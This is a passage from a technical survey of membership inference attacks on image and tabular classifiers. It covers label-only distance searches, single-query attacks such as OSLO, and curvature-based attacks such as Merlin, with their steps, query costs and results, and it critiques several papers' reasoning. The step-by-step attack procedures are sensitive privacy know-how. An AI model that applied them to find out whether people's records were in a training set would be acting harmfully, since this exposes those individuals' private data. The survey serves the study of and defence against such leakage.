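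On a CIFAR-10 model with 2,500 training images, a label-only search using about 2,500 queries per record did as well as a white-box search for the nearest adversarial example. Those queries would cost roughly $0.25 per record at the prices of a commercial image-recognition service.

### Noise and shifted copies

Random noise gives a cruder estimate of the distance without any search. If the attacker adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value of a two-class linear classifier with weight vector w, the logit changes by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. A correctly classified record at distance d from the boundary therefore keeps its label with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The attacker submits many noisy copies, estimates this probability from the fraction that keep the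 label, and solves for d.

With σ = 0.05, a record 0.05 from the boundary keeps its label in 84% of noisy copies, and a record 0.10 away keeps it in 98%. The estimate is imprecise when there are few copies. With 100, the measured share typically varies by about four points either side of 84%, so the estimated distance falls between roughly 0.043 and 0.058. For records made of yes-or-no features, the attacker flips each feature with a small probability instead of adding noise.

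On CIFAR-10, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that noise was the best of their label-only signals below about 300 queries per record. With more queries, the boundary search did better. The noise attacks on tables of records used 10,000 queries each.

The attacker can also submit the record along with slightly rotated or shifted copies, note which ones the model classifies correctly, and pass the pattern to a small classifier tuned on a shadow model. Rotation takes three queries, and shifts totalling d pixels take 4d + 1. At best, this beat the gap attack by three or four percentage points on CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 8° and shifts of one or two pixels. Smaller changes rarely altered the label, and larger ones altered it for members and non-members alike. The attack was much stronger when the model had trained on shifted copies, because some of the submitted images were then, in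 effect, training data.

### When the model classifies every candidate correctly

These accuracies and AUCs include the misclassified records, which the gap attack would catch anyway. Xu measured the effect in 2023 by running the HopSkipJump attack on an ordinary mixture of member and non-member images and on a set containing only images that the model classified correctly.

| Target model | AUC, ordinary set | AUC, correct only | Members found at 1% false positives, ordinary set | Same, correct only |
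|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 training images | 0.698 | 0.629 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 0.822 | 0.727 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 50,000 | 0.784 | 0.672 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 30,000 | 0.832 | 0.719 | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Among correctly classified images, the distance gave an AUC of 0.63 to 0.73, so it carries some information about membership beyond correctness. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the attack did no better than guessing on three of the four models. As with the white-box scores, the largest distances mostly belong to easy images, whether or not they are members.

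### The starting image and the relative distance

The search can also give different distances for the same image. Each run starts from a random image in some other class, and it tends to follow that class's boundary even when another class is closer. Xu ran HopSkipJump ten times on each of 200 correctly classified images. For 64 of the CIFAR-10 images and 118 of the CIFAR-100 images, the standard deviation of the distance was more than a tenth of its average. Nearly all the images whose ten runs ended in the same class had stable distances.

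Xu's remedy is to start a search from a known image of each of the other classes, run these searches in parallel, and drop the classes whose distances shrink slowly. In a separate comparison, this came within 10% of the shortest distance found by any method for 199 of 200 images, while the ordinary search did so for 107. Xu's method requires a correctly classified example of each class, but far fewer queries than running every search to the end.

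Better distances alone hardly helped the attacker, raising the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.629 to 0.638. Xu therefore also changed the score to a relative distance. The attacker shifts the image by one pixel up, down, left and right, and subtracts the average distance of the shifted copies from the distance of the original. If the shifted copies were not in the training data, their distances approximate the distance the original would have had if it were not a member. An easy non-member lies far from the boundary, but so do its shifted copies, so its relative distance is small.

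With both changes, the CIFAR-10 attack reached an AUC of 0.715. It found 4.0% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, and 1.4% at a rate of 0.1%. Judging by the published percentages, the test seems to have used about 500 members and 500 non-members. If so, 1.4% is seven images, and a false positive rate of 0.1% allows no false positives.

The relative distance also assumes that the model was not trained on a member's neighbouring copies. This assumption often fails, because CIFAR networks are commonly trained on shifted copies, which may include those neighbours. Their distances would then rise along with the original's, and the difference would shrink. Measuring four extra distances also multiplies the attack's already large number of queries by about five.

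### Replacing the search with one query

Sending thousands of queries per record costs money and is easy to notice. The search keeps returning to the decision boundary, where the model's top probability is unusually low, and a service provider can look for that pattern. Two papers from 2024 describe attacks that do nearly all the work on models the attacker trains and query the target only once per record.

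Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Query Once*, start from the idea that training on a record pushes the nearby decision boundary away from it. They call the small region between the old and new boundaries the improvement area. A model puts inputs from this region in the record's class only if it trained on the record.

To find such an input, the attacker trains 16 pairs of models that differ only in whether the record was in their training data. The attacker then uses gradient descent to alter the input until the models trained with the record give it the record's label and the others give it the runner-up class. The attacker submits the result to the target and calls the record a member if the target returns the record's label. This requires new models for every record, so an offline version reduces the computation by using only models trained without the record. It also adds a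 penalty that keeps the input close to the record.

On a CIFAR-10 model with 2,500 training images, the full single-query attack was right 81.7% of the time and its offline version 79.2%. The boundary search was right 81.4% of the time with more than 20,000 queries per record, and the gap attack 67.9%. Wu and colleagues also tested the attacks on the 100 members and 100 non-members with the largest boundary distances, for which the gap attack is no better than guessing. On these records, the boundary search was right between 53% and 54% of the time, depending on the norm, and the single query between 61% and 65%.

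Wu and colleagues report no true positive rates at low false positive rates, because their attack outputs only yes or no, with no score to threshold. In their experiments, giving more weight to the models trained without the record raises precision but lowers the share of members found, so the attacker has some control over this trade-off. Wu and colleagues did not use it to reach very low false positive rates.

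Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) designed *OSLO*, a one-query attack, for that purpose. The attacker trains several networks of different designs on similar data and divides them into source models and validation models.

1. The attacker perturbs the record to raise the loss on the source models, increasing the permitted perturbation in steps of 1/255 of the pixel range.
2. After each change, the attacker checks the validation models' confidence in the correct class. When it falls below a chosen level, such as 1%, the attacker stops.
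3. The attacker submits the perturbed record to the target. If the target still gives the correct label, the attacker calls the record a member.

The validation models never trained on the record, so the perturbation is about large enough to fool a model that didn't train on it. Each record therefore gets its own test, and images that are easy to classify get larger perturbations. When Peng and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 image the same maximum perturbation of 16/255, the attack found 2.3% of members and wrongly flagged 1.4% of non-members. With individual perturbations and a 1% confidence level, it found 7.8% of members and wrongly flagged 0.9% of non-members.

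Lowering the confidence level makes the attack more conservative. The next table gives the best precision that each of several attacks reached on a CIFAR-10 ResNet while finding more than 1% of members.

| Attack | Queries to the target | Best precision |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack | One per image in the attacker's dataset | 60.9% |
| Shifted and rotated copies | About 10 per record | 69.2% |
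| Gaussian noise | About 700 per record | 61.3% |
| HopSkipJump | About 6,000 per record | 64.5% |
| QEBA (a variant with a cheaper direction estimate) | About 6,000 per record | 71.4% |
| OSLO | 1 per record | 96.2% |

OSLO found about 5% of members at that precision. If one record in ten were a member, instead of one in two, about 74% of the records it flagged would be members, which is still useful to an attacker. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet, OSLO found 6.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, against 0.3% for the best of the other label-only attacks. At a rate of 1%, the figures were 18.9% and 2.7%. The test had 1,000 non-members, so a rate of 0.1% means one false positive, which makes the comparison at 0.1% less certain than the one at 1%.

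This method requires the attacker to train models. Peng and colleagues used 12 for CIFAR-10 and 18 for CIFAR-100, each taking up to 1.9 hours to train on an older graphics processor. They assumed that the attacker has as much data as the target's owner, from the same source, but did not assume that the attacker knows the target's design.

### Fewer queries in 2025 and 2026

*Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DHAttack, which measures the distance to a label change along one line instead of searching for the shortest distance. The attack moves the record towards a fixed image, such as a completely white one, and counts the steps before the label changes. It uses equal steps instead of bisection because the label may change several times along the line in a complicated network.

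This distance depends heavily on the direction, so it means little by itself. The attacker therefore measures it on several shadow models that did not train on the record and fits a normal distribution to the results. The membership score is the fraction of that distribution below the target model's distance. Suppose a record keeps its label for 9 steps on average on the shadow models, with a standard deviation of 2, and for 13 steps on the target. The target's distance is two standard deviations above the average, so the score is 0.977. This is essentially the offline version of LiRA with distance in place of confidence.

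Li and colleagues give an example of why finding the shortest distance takes so many queries. After 500 queries, the search put one member 0.426 from the boundary and one non-member 0.570 from it. After 2,000 queries, the distances were 0.387 and 0.115, so the member was now farther away than the non-member. Along the fixed line, ten queries were enough to put the member at 0.700 and the non-member at 0.200, and further queries changed these distances only slightly.

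With 5 to 30 queries per record, DHAttack found more than ten times as many members as any of the compared attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1% in some tests, including one on a small CIFAR-10 network. The older label-only attacks find so few members at that rate that a tenfold gain may still mean finding only a few per cent of members. The attacker must also use the target model once to label a reference dataset, which took 20,000 queries in the main experiments. Those experiments also assume that the attacker knows the target's architecture and training settings. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) uses a fixed-direction distance modelled on DHAttack as its label-only baseline.

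*LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reuses the idea behind the transfer attack. The attacker copies the target once and then runs the boundary search on the copy, which requires no further queries to the target. To build the copy, the attacker starts from a small set of records and generates altered versions. From these, the attacker selects a varied set on which the current copy is least certain, favouring those near records that the copy gets most wrong. The target labels the selected records, the attacker trains the copy on them, and the cycle repeats.

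On Purchase, Texas and Locations data, the accuracy of membership inference on the copy was within about one percentage point of its accuracy on the target. Copying the target took about as many queries as a conventional label-only attack would use on 1% of the training records. With 10,000 training records and 2,500 queries per record, that is still 250,000 queries. Oksuz and colleagues accept that the conventional attack may be better for someone who wants to check only a few people.

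As Oksuz and colleagues describe it, their attack classes a record as a member if its distance to the copy's boundary is below the threshold, whereas the other distance attacks class it as a member if the distance is above. If members lie farther from the boundary, the below-threshold rule would do worse than guessing, so it may be an error in the write-up. As Hamdache and colleagues warned, members are not always farther away, but Oksuz and colleagues set the threshold from random inputs, which cannot reveal which side the members are on.

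## What happens on the way to an adversarial example

The distance attacks search for an adversarial example and use only the distance the input had to move before the label changed. The search also produces a series of altered inputs between the record and the boundary, the model's output on each, and the number of steps taken. Several attacks use this information as a membership signal.

### Peaks of confidence

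Jalalzai and colleagues began their 2022 attack with the conjecture that a classifier is overconfident on its members because training leaves a local peak of confidence around each of them, while the output is flatter around new records. They expected a small change to the input to alter the output more at a member than at a non-member. They also expected a member to need a larger change before the prediction switches, because its confidence starts higher. These expectations are in tension, because a member with a steeper peak is farther from the boundary only if training has raised its margin by a larger factor than its slope.

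They tested the first expectation on 2,000 artificial points in four classes. They trained a network with two hidden layers of ten units on some of the points and kept the rest as non-members. They then moved each point by a random amount towards the centre of the nearest other class, and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the model's highest probabilities before and after the move. The test's p-value is low when two sets of numbers are unlikely to come from the same distribution. As the moves got larger, the p-value fell faster for members than for non-members. In a similar test on the points themselves, the p-values fell at about the same rate for both groups, so the difference was not simply due to members being moved further.

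This is weak evidence for individual peaks. With two input coordinates, such a network has only 184 parameters, which seems too few to form a separate peak around each training point. The published noise formula also moves each point away from the other class, although Jalalzai and colleagues describe and draw a move towards it.

Another experiment used a classifier trained to detect glasses on nine photographs of each of 39 people. The highest probability it gave any answer tended to be larger on a tenth photograph of those people than on photographs of a fortieth person. The extra confidence may therefore extend to other photographs of the people in the training set, which would help an attacker who doesn't have the exact training image. But only one person was left out of training, and that person's ten photographs may just have been harder to classify.

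### The length of the path

If members sit on peaks, an attacker could measure how much the model's output changes on the way down. Jalalzai and colleagues used total variation for this. The total variation of a function f on an interval is the total amount its value moves up and down, like the metres a walker climbs plus the metres they descend, whatever the horizontal distance. Formally, it is the supremum of Σ|f(x_k) − f(x_{k−1})| over all choices of points x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ that run from one end of the interval to the other. If f is differentiable, it equals the integral of |f′|.

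The attack, which they named Sisyphos, works as follows.

1. The attacker uses FAB, the search for the shortest perturbation, to find a perturbation v that changes the prediction on the record x. FAB needs the model's gradients, so this is a white-box attack.
2. The attacker evaluates the model at x + tv for t = 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1, and notes the highest probability γ(t) at each point. As long as the prediction is correct, γ(t) is the model's confidence.
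3. The score is the sum of |γ(k/N) − γ((k−1)/N)| for k from 1 to N.
4. The attacker calls the record a member if the score reaches a threshold.

The sum approximates the total variation of γ and can only underestimate it, because it misses any rise and fall between neighbouring points. Jalalzai and colleagues show that the error is at most m·s/N, where m is the number of stretches on which γ only rises or only falls, s is the maximum absolute slope of γ, and N is the number of steps. The bound holds if the steps are no longer than the shortest stretch. With three stretches, a maximum slope of 2 and 100 steps, the error is at most 0.06.

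Suppose the probability falls at every step. Each absolute difference is γ((k−1)/N) − γ(k/N), and the intermediate values cancel in the sum, leaving γ(0) − γ(1). A path that falls from 0.98 at the record to 0.50 at the boundary therefore has length 0.48, regardless of its steepness or the distance between the two points. If the probabilities are instead 0.98, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.50, the length is 0.28 + 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.78. The extra 0.30 is twice the rise of 0.15, because the probability has to fall by that amount again. In general, the length is the overall drop plus twice the sum of the rises.

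With two classes, the probability at the boundary is always 0.50. If the probability never rises along the path, path length therefore gives the same ranking of records as confidence, which the attacker could get from a single query. With more classes, the probability at the boundary can vary. If a third class has a probability of 0.20, the two leading classes tie at 0.40, and the drop from 0.98 is 0.58. Path length thus adds information beyond confidence mainly when the probability rises as well as falls along the path.

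In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) defined nearly the same quantity for another purpose. They studied adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool, and wanted to identify records near the boundary. One of their measures is the drop in the correct class's probability from a record to its adversarial example. They considered it so similar to the margin at the record itself that they focused their experiments on other measures.

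The length of the path also depends on where the search stops. Beyond the boundary, the highest probability belongs to the wrong class and rises again. Continuing the search until the model is 99% confident in the wrong class adds 0.49 to the length, so the score would partly measure how far the search went past the boundary.

### Does path length include distance as a special case?

Jalalzai and colleagues remark that if the classifier is Lipschitz, their rule covers the adversarial-distance attack. A function is Lipschitz with constant λ if its output never changes by more than λ times the distance that the input moves. Applying this to every step of the path gives

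path length ≤ λ‖v‖.

However, they write this bound as an equality in their proof, and conclude that a threshold τ on path length is the same as a threshold τ/λ on distance. The inequality shows only that a path of length at least τ implies a distance of at least τ/λ. The converse fails unless the probability changes at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary.

Suppose a model has λ = 5 and two images have paths with no rises. The model gives the first image, which is 0.1 from the boundary, a probability of 0.98. It gives the second, which is 0.4 from the boundary, a probability of 0.60. Both satisfy the Lipschitz condition, with path lengths of 0.48 and 0.10. A threshold of 0.45 on path length accepts only the first image, while the supposedly equivalent threshold of 0.09 on distance accepts both. No distance threshold can accept the first image and reject the second, because the second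 is farther from the boundary.

Path length and distance can therefore perform differently as membership scores. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, path length had an AUC of 0.59 and distance had an AUC of 0.54. On 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, the path-length attack was right 57% of the time and the distance attack 54%. Path length also did better than distance when Jalalzai and colleagues removed the padding that had affected the earlier experiments.

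They compared path length only with distance, so confidence alone might explain the gain. In the earlier example, the member has a margin of 6 and a slope of 20, and the non-member has a margin of 2 and a slope of 5. Distance ranks them in the wrong order, at 0.3 and 0.4. If confidence never rose along either path, the path lengths would be 0.498 and 0.381, which is the right order, but the loss also ranks them correctly. Comparing path length with the loss on the same images would show whether members' paths rise and fall more. Without rises, path length also barely separates images with high confidence. In the two-class case, confidences of 0.99 and 0.999 give lengths of 0.490 and 0.499. Easy non-members fall in the same range, which makes it hard to find members at a low false positive rate.

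### Masking the most important pixels

Later attacks have tracked the model's confidence along other paths. Some services return an explanation with each prediction, such as a map of how much each pixel contributed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use such explanations, lists explanation-guided perturbation as one of three main ways in which explanations reveal membership. *TIER* (Sharma, Fok and Thing, 2026) aims to defend against a version in which the attacker masks the most important pixels in stages, records the confidence after each stage, then does the same starting from the least important pixels. A classifier trained on sequences produced the same way from a shadow model then judges membership. The attack requires score-based access, the explanations, and data similar to the training set.

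Sharma and colleagues measured the effect on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. They replaced the most important pixels with the image's average brightness and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, which is zero for identical predictions and grows as they differ. The divergence averaged 2.6 for members and 2.2 for non-members with 10% of the pixels masked, 4.6 and 3.8 with 20% masked, and 8.0 and 7.7 with 50% masked.

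Members' predictions changed faster than non-members', as the peak conjecture implies. Part of the gap could arise because non-members tend to start with less certain predictions. Masking a fifth of an image is also a far larger change than a typical adversarial perturbation, so the result reveals little about the model's behaviour very close to the record. The next section considers whether members sit on peaks or plateaus at that smaller scale.

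### Counting the steps

In the attack that Xue and colleagues presented at AAAI 2026, the attacker counts the iterations that a search takes to produce an adversarial example, and calls the record a member if the count reaches a threshold. The attack ignores the model's output along the path. Xue and colleagues abbreviate its name to IMIA, but Du and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their imitative attack, so "iteration-count attack" is a clearer name. The choice of search depends on the attacker's access to the model.

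- With score-based access, the attacker uses SimBA. At each iteration, this search picks a random pattern from a fixed set, and adds it to the image or subtracts it if doing so lowers the probability of the correct class. The steps have size 0.05, and the search stops after 300 iterations at the latest.
- With label-only access, the attacker uses HopSkipJump, with up to 100 iterations. This search starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, so the attacker can't count until the first adversarial example appears. Xue and colleagues count until the example meets their requirements, which they do not spell out.
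- With white-box access, the attacker uses projected gradient descent (PGD) from a random starting point. It takes up to 50 steps of 0.001 and may change no pixel by more than 3/255.

Xue and colleagues trained four networks on each of three image sets and used 3,000 members and 3,000 non-members in each test of the attack. The next table gives the white-box AUCs for two of the image sets.

| Network | CIFAR-100: loss | CIFAR-100: distance | CIFAR-100: step count | CIFAR-10: loss | CIFAR-10: distance | CIFAR-10: step count |
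|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.892 | 0.884 | 0.961 | 0.723 | 0.755 | 0.745 |
| ResNeXt | 0.685 | 0.662 | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.742 | 0.745 |
| VGG | 0.700 | 0.647 | 0.715 | 0.651 | 0.659 | 0.670 |
| DenseNet | 0.733 | 0.664 | 0.734 | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.763 |

Across all three datasets, including STL-10, the step count beat the loss in ten of twelve cases, but by more than 0.03 in only three. With score-based access, the step count beat the best of three scores computed from the model's probabilities in seven of twelve cases. With label-only access, the AUCs for step count and distance never differed by more than 0.03.

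This close agreement with distance is expected, because the step count largely measures distance. SimBA's patterns are perpendicular to one another, so n successful steps of 0.05 produce a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.05√n, or 0.5 after 100 steps. Only failed attempts add anything else to the count. In PGD, a pixel that always moves in the same direction has moved by 0.001 times the number of steps. Xue and colleagues have given opposite explanations of the link. In their 2025 preprint, they wrote that members need more iterations because members are closer to the boundary, but in the published version they wrote that members are farther away.

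A step count is also a crude measure of distance. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) had already used the smallest number of PGD steps needed to fool the network as a proxy for distance when choosing which training records to weight more heavily. Wang and colleagues objected that the count takes only a few values and depends on how the search is run. In their example, ordinary PGD stalled after about 14 steps and had not fooled the network by its limit of 50. A version with momentum and an adjustable step size fooled the same network on the same image at about step 15.

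Step size also matters. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on small networks that classify images of clothing. With steps of 0.025, an ordinarily trained network misclassified most images after the first step, leaving almost no steps to count. Xue and colleagues avoid this with steps 25 times smaller, but they also limit the perturbation. A pixel that starts at its original value reaches that limit after about 12 steps, and the remaining steps can only rearrange the changes. If every image that is still classified correctly after all 50 steps gets the same count, no threshold can separate members from non-members among them. These images have the highest scores, so they determine how many members the attack can find at a low false positive rate.

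Xue and colleagues plot full ROC curves but give no true positive rates at low false positive rates. They also leave out LiRA, RMIA and the single-query attacks, on the grounds that those require the attacker to train models. Their attack is faster for a few records. They report that training one shadow model on CIFAR-10 takes 30 minutes, while their attack takes 0.7 seconds per record with SimBA, 3.8 seconds with HopSkipJump and 0.03 seconds with PGD. In 30 minutes, an attacker could test about 2,500 records with SimBA or 480 with HopSkipJump.

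### LeakBoost

In LeakBoost, Kravchik Taub and colleagues (2026) also change an image step by step, but to match the network's internal activity on the candidate record rather than to alter the prediction. The attacker then tests the resulting image for signs of membership.

1. The attacker feeds the candidate image to the network and records its activations, the values that the network computes at chosen layers.
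2. Starting from random noise, the attacker adjusts the pixels of a probe image to reduce the average squared difference between its activations and the recorded ones. This takes 80 or 120 steps.
3. The attacker passes the probe image to an existing white-box attack called GLiR. GLiR computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. It assumes that these gradients follow one bell-shaped distribution for members and another for non-members, and calculates how much better the first fits.

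The table compares GLiR on the original images with GLiR on the probe images. The accuracy gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Data and network | Accuracy gap | AUC, original | AUC, probe | Members found at 1% false positives, original | Same, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 5 | 0.534 | 0.811 | 0.9% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 14 | 0.578 | 0.885 | 1.3% | 20.2% |
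| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 9 | 0.557 | 0.546 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10 | 0.584 | 0.530 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100, small vision transformer | 22 | 0.624 | 0.838 | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 34 | 0.675 | 0.653 | 1.6% | 30.5% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 28 | 0.637 | 0.591 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 37 | 0.718 | 0.678 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Probe images produce very large gains on the transformer and AlexNet. The AlexNet result on CIFAR-100 resembles the narrow attack in the introduction. The AUC is slightly lower with probe images, but the attack finds 30.5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. If one record in ten were a member, about 77% of the records it flagged would be members. On the ResNet and DenseNet models, the probe images made little difference or lowered the AUC.

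The probe images helped only GLiR. When Kravchik Taub and colleagues used them in three other white-box attacks, including the adversarial-distance attack, the results barely changed or got worse. They attribute the difference to GLiR's direct use of gradients. On the transformer, the signal was strongest after 80 steps and had almost vanished after 200, so the attack has to stop before the probe image matches the record too closely.

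An attacker would have trouble finding these settings. Kravchik Taub and colleagues tried combinations of three step counts, three learning rates, four groups of layers and two ways of limiting pixel values. For each network, they chose the best combination using 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members. This conflicts with their description of the attacker, who has the parameters and similar data but no individual training records. An auditor who owns the training data could tune the attack this way. An outsider would have to tune it on a reference model and hope that the settings carry over, which is doubtful for AlexNet on CIFAR-100, where small changes in the settings made the signal much weaker.

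The pattern across networks is also puzzling. The transformer on CIFAR-10 has the smallest accuracy gap of the eight models, yet the attack's AUC on it was 0.81. The CIFAR-10 ResNet learned 99.8% of its training images, yet the attack did no better than guessing at a false positive rate of 1%. Kravchik Taub and colleagues suggest that transformers and shallow networks leak more when an attacker probes them in this way. Another possibility is that the probe images amplify some difference between CIFAR's training images, which supplied the members in the final test, and its official test images, which supplied the non-members. Padding created a difference of that kind in the 2022 experiments. Running the attack on the same images with a network that trained on none of them would distinguish the two explanations, because membership could not then explain an AUC well above 0.5.

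## Loss change and curvature around a data point

An adversarial search follows the direction in which the prediction changes soonest. An attacker can also move the record at random and measure the average change in loss. That average depends on how sharply the loss surface curves around the record. Published experiments seem to disagree on whether the surface curves more around members or around non-members.

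### The average rise under random noise

Write L(x) for the loss at a record x, with the correct label held fixed. The gradient g lists the slope of the loss along each input value, and the Hessian H is the matrix of its second derivatives. For a small movement ξ,

L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + g·ξ + ½ ξᵀHξ.

Suppose the attacker draws every entry of ξ independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². The slope term g·ξ averages to zero, because each entry is as likely to be positive as negative. The curvature term is half the sum of H_ij·ξ_i·ξ_j over all pairs of input values. The product ξ_i·ξ_j averages to zero for two different values and to s² for a value paired with itself, so only the diagonal entries of H contribute:

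average rise ≈ ½ s² tr(H).

The input loss curvature is the trace tr(H), the sum of the diagonal entries of H. If s = 0.1 and the trace is 40, the loss rises by 0.2 on average.

The trace sums the curvature over all input dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a trace of 40 means an average of 0.013 per dimension. Random noise moves the image slightly in all of these dimensions, so it mostly misses a single steep direction that an adversarial search would find. A record can therefore have low curvature and still lie close to the decision boundary.

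### Merlin and Morgan

In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) built Merlin, an attack based on whether the loss rises or falls around a data point. It needs score-based access to the model.

1. The attacker queries the model on the record and computes the loss.
2. The attacker adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every input value and computes the loss again.
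3. After 100 repetitions, the attacker counts the share of noisy copies with a higher loss than the record.
4. The attacker calls the record a member if this share reaches a threshold, which the attacker has chosen on a separate model trained on similar data.

Jayaraman and colleagues expected overfitting to leave members near a local minimum of the loss, where almost any movement raises the loss. They expected movement around non-members to raise and lower it equally often.

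The expansion gives a more exact account. The slope term g·ξ has a standard deviation of s‖g‖₂. If the curvature is spread over many directions, the curvature term stays close to its average of ½ s² tr(H). The share of movements that raise the loss is then about

Φ(s·tr(H) / (2‖g‖₂)),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, as before. With s = 0.01 and a trace of 40, the share is 52% for a gradient of length 4, 58% for a gradient of length 1 and 98% for a gradient of length 0.1. At an exact local minimum the gradient is zero and every small movement raises the loss. Merlin thus measures curvature relative to slope. In a two-class linear classifier, where the loss depends only on the logit, half of all movements raise the loss whatever the record, so Merlin would find nothing.

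The main test used Purchase-100X, an enlarged version of the Purchase-100 shopping data, and a network with two hidden layers that correctly classified all 10,000 of its training records and 71% of new ones. On average, the loss rose for 57% of movements around members and 52% around non-members, with a standard deviation of about 17 points in both groups. Most members were evidently not near a minimum of the loss. Merlin's highest advantage across all thresholds was 21 points, compared with 62 for the loss attack.

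Merlin did better when the attacker wanted few false positives. The loss was exactly zero for 959 of 10,000 non-members, so no loss threshold could bring the false positive rate below about 10%. With a target false positive rate of 1%, Merlin reached a precision of 85%. That precision and its advantage of 3.4 points imply that it found about 4% of members and wrongly flagged 0.7% of non-members. At its strictest threshold, it reached a precision of 93% but found only about ten members.

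Some easy non-members also lie near a local minimum of the loss. When a model is confident, its loss is close to e^(−m), where m is the margin. Raising the margin equally all around a record shrinks the loss, the gradient and the Hessian by the same factor, so the share of movements that raise the loss, which Merlin measures, stays the same. Merlin therefore can't distinguish a member with a loss of 0.0003 from an easy non-member with a loss of 0.000001. Jayaraman and colleagues' second attack, Morgan, adds a lower and an upper limit on the loss. On Purchase-100X, it classified a record as a member if at least 88% of movements raised the loss and the loss was between 0.000034 and 0.0006.

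The table gives the highest precision each attack reached, averaged over five training runs. RCV1X is a set of news articles in 52 topics.

| Data | Non-members per member | Loss attack | Merlin | Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100X | 1 | 73% | 93% | 98% |
| Purchase-100X | 10 | 21% | 70% | 98% |
| RCV1X | 1 | 58% | 99% | 100% |
| RCV1X | 10 | 12% | 74% | 93% |

Morgan's precision is high, but with equal numbers of members and non-members it found only about 0.1% of members on Purchase-100X and 0.4% on RCV1X. That is enough to show that a model leaks the membership of some records, but not to reconstruct its training set.

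Merlin counts only strict increases in loss, so it misses members around which the loss is perfectly flat. For a considerable number of members, none of the 100 movements changed the loss. Merlin was also not much better than the loss attack on a CIFAR-100 network that classified only 48% of its training images correctly. Jayaraman and colleagues attribute this to the high loss on members, which had not reached a minimum.

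The noise was also larger than its standard deviation of 0.01 suggests. Jayaraman and colleagues scaled every record to a length of at most 1, while the noise has a typical length of 0.24 for a record with 600 values and 0.77 for the Texas-100 hospital records, which have 6,000. With noise this large, the second-order expansion shows how the attack works but can't predict the exact shares. Later researchers adapted the comparison with nearby inputs for use on text, and others used the curvature itself.

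### Curvature as a membership score

In *Curvature Clues* (NeurIPS 2024), Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy found that ImageNet training images had lower input loss curvature, on average, than test images. The researchers explain that training puts the training images in flat regions of low loss, while test images lie slightly to the side, where the loss surface is more curved.

The attack is LiRA with curvature in place of confidence, so the attacker fits the two bell curves to curvature scores. Like LiRA, it tests each image separately, which accounts for images that have high curvature in every model. It also works whether training on an image raises or lowers its curvature, so a successful attack is not by itself evidence that members have low curvature.

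An attacker with score-based access can estimate the trace without gradients. It draws two vectors u and v with random ±1 entries and queries the model at the four points x ± hu ± hv, with h = 0.001. Adding the losses at the two points where the signs agree and subtracting the other two cancels the loss and the gradient, leaving 4h²·uᵀHv. The attacker divides this by 4h² and multiplies by u·v. The average over many random draws approaches the trace because the contributions from the off-diagonal entries of H average out.

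Ravikumar and colleagues averaged ten draws, which takes 40 queries for each copy of an image. For a CIFAR image, u·v is typically about 55 in size, with either sign equally likely, so ten draws give a very noisy estimate. The attack also needs precise outputs. With h = 0.001 and a trace of 40, the loss rises by only 0.00004 on average, and a service that rounded its probabilities to three decimal places would hide this.

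The next table gives AUCs for attacks on ResNets. The attacker used 64 shadow models for the CIFAR datasets and 52 for ImageNet, and used both each image and its mirror image.

| Attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, log version | 0.775 | 0.935 | 0.688 |
| Curvature, ratio version | 0.723 | 0.902 | 0.589 |
| LiRA | 0.735 | 0.889 | 0.617 |
| Best of the other attacks | 0.765 | 0.909 | 0.673 |
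| Loss attack | 0.632 | 0.821 | 0.604 |

The log version did best on every dataset, but it beat the next best method by less than 0.03. The ratio version did worse than LiRA on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The order changed at a low false positive rate. On CIFAR-100, at 0.1%, the ratio version found 23.9% of members, LiRA 15.8% and the log version 8.3%.

According to the printed formulas, these two versions should produce the same ROC curve. One score is the ratio of the heights of the two bell curves, and the other is the negative logarithm of that ratio. The logarithm keeps the order of the scores, and the minus sign only reverses it. Since the results differ, the code must compute something the formulas don't describe. The paper's discussion of limitations also calls the log version non-parametric, which doesn't match its formula.

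An attacker who has the model's parameters can estimate curvature more accurately. On CIFAR-10, the better estimate raised the AUC of the ratio version from 0.589 to 0.685 and that of the log version from 0.688 to 0.742. Much of the attack's weakness on CIFAR-10 therefore came from noise in the curvature estimate.

The gains were also smaller on a model that had learned less from its training images. For a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet and then tuned on CIFAR-100, the ratio version found 1.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, and LiRA found 1.4%. In 2026, Jebreel and Sánchez also found that LiRA was weaker on pre-trained models.

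### The bound on distinguishability

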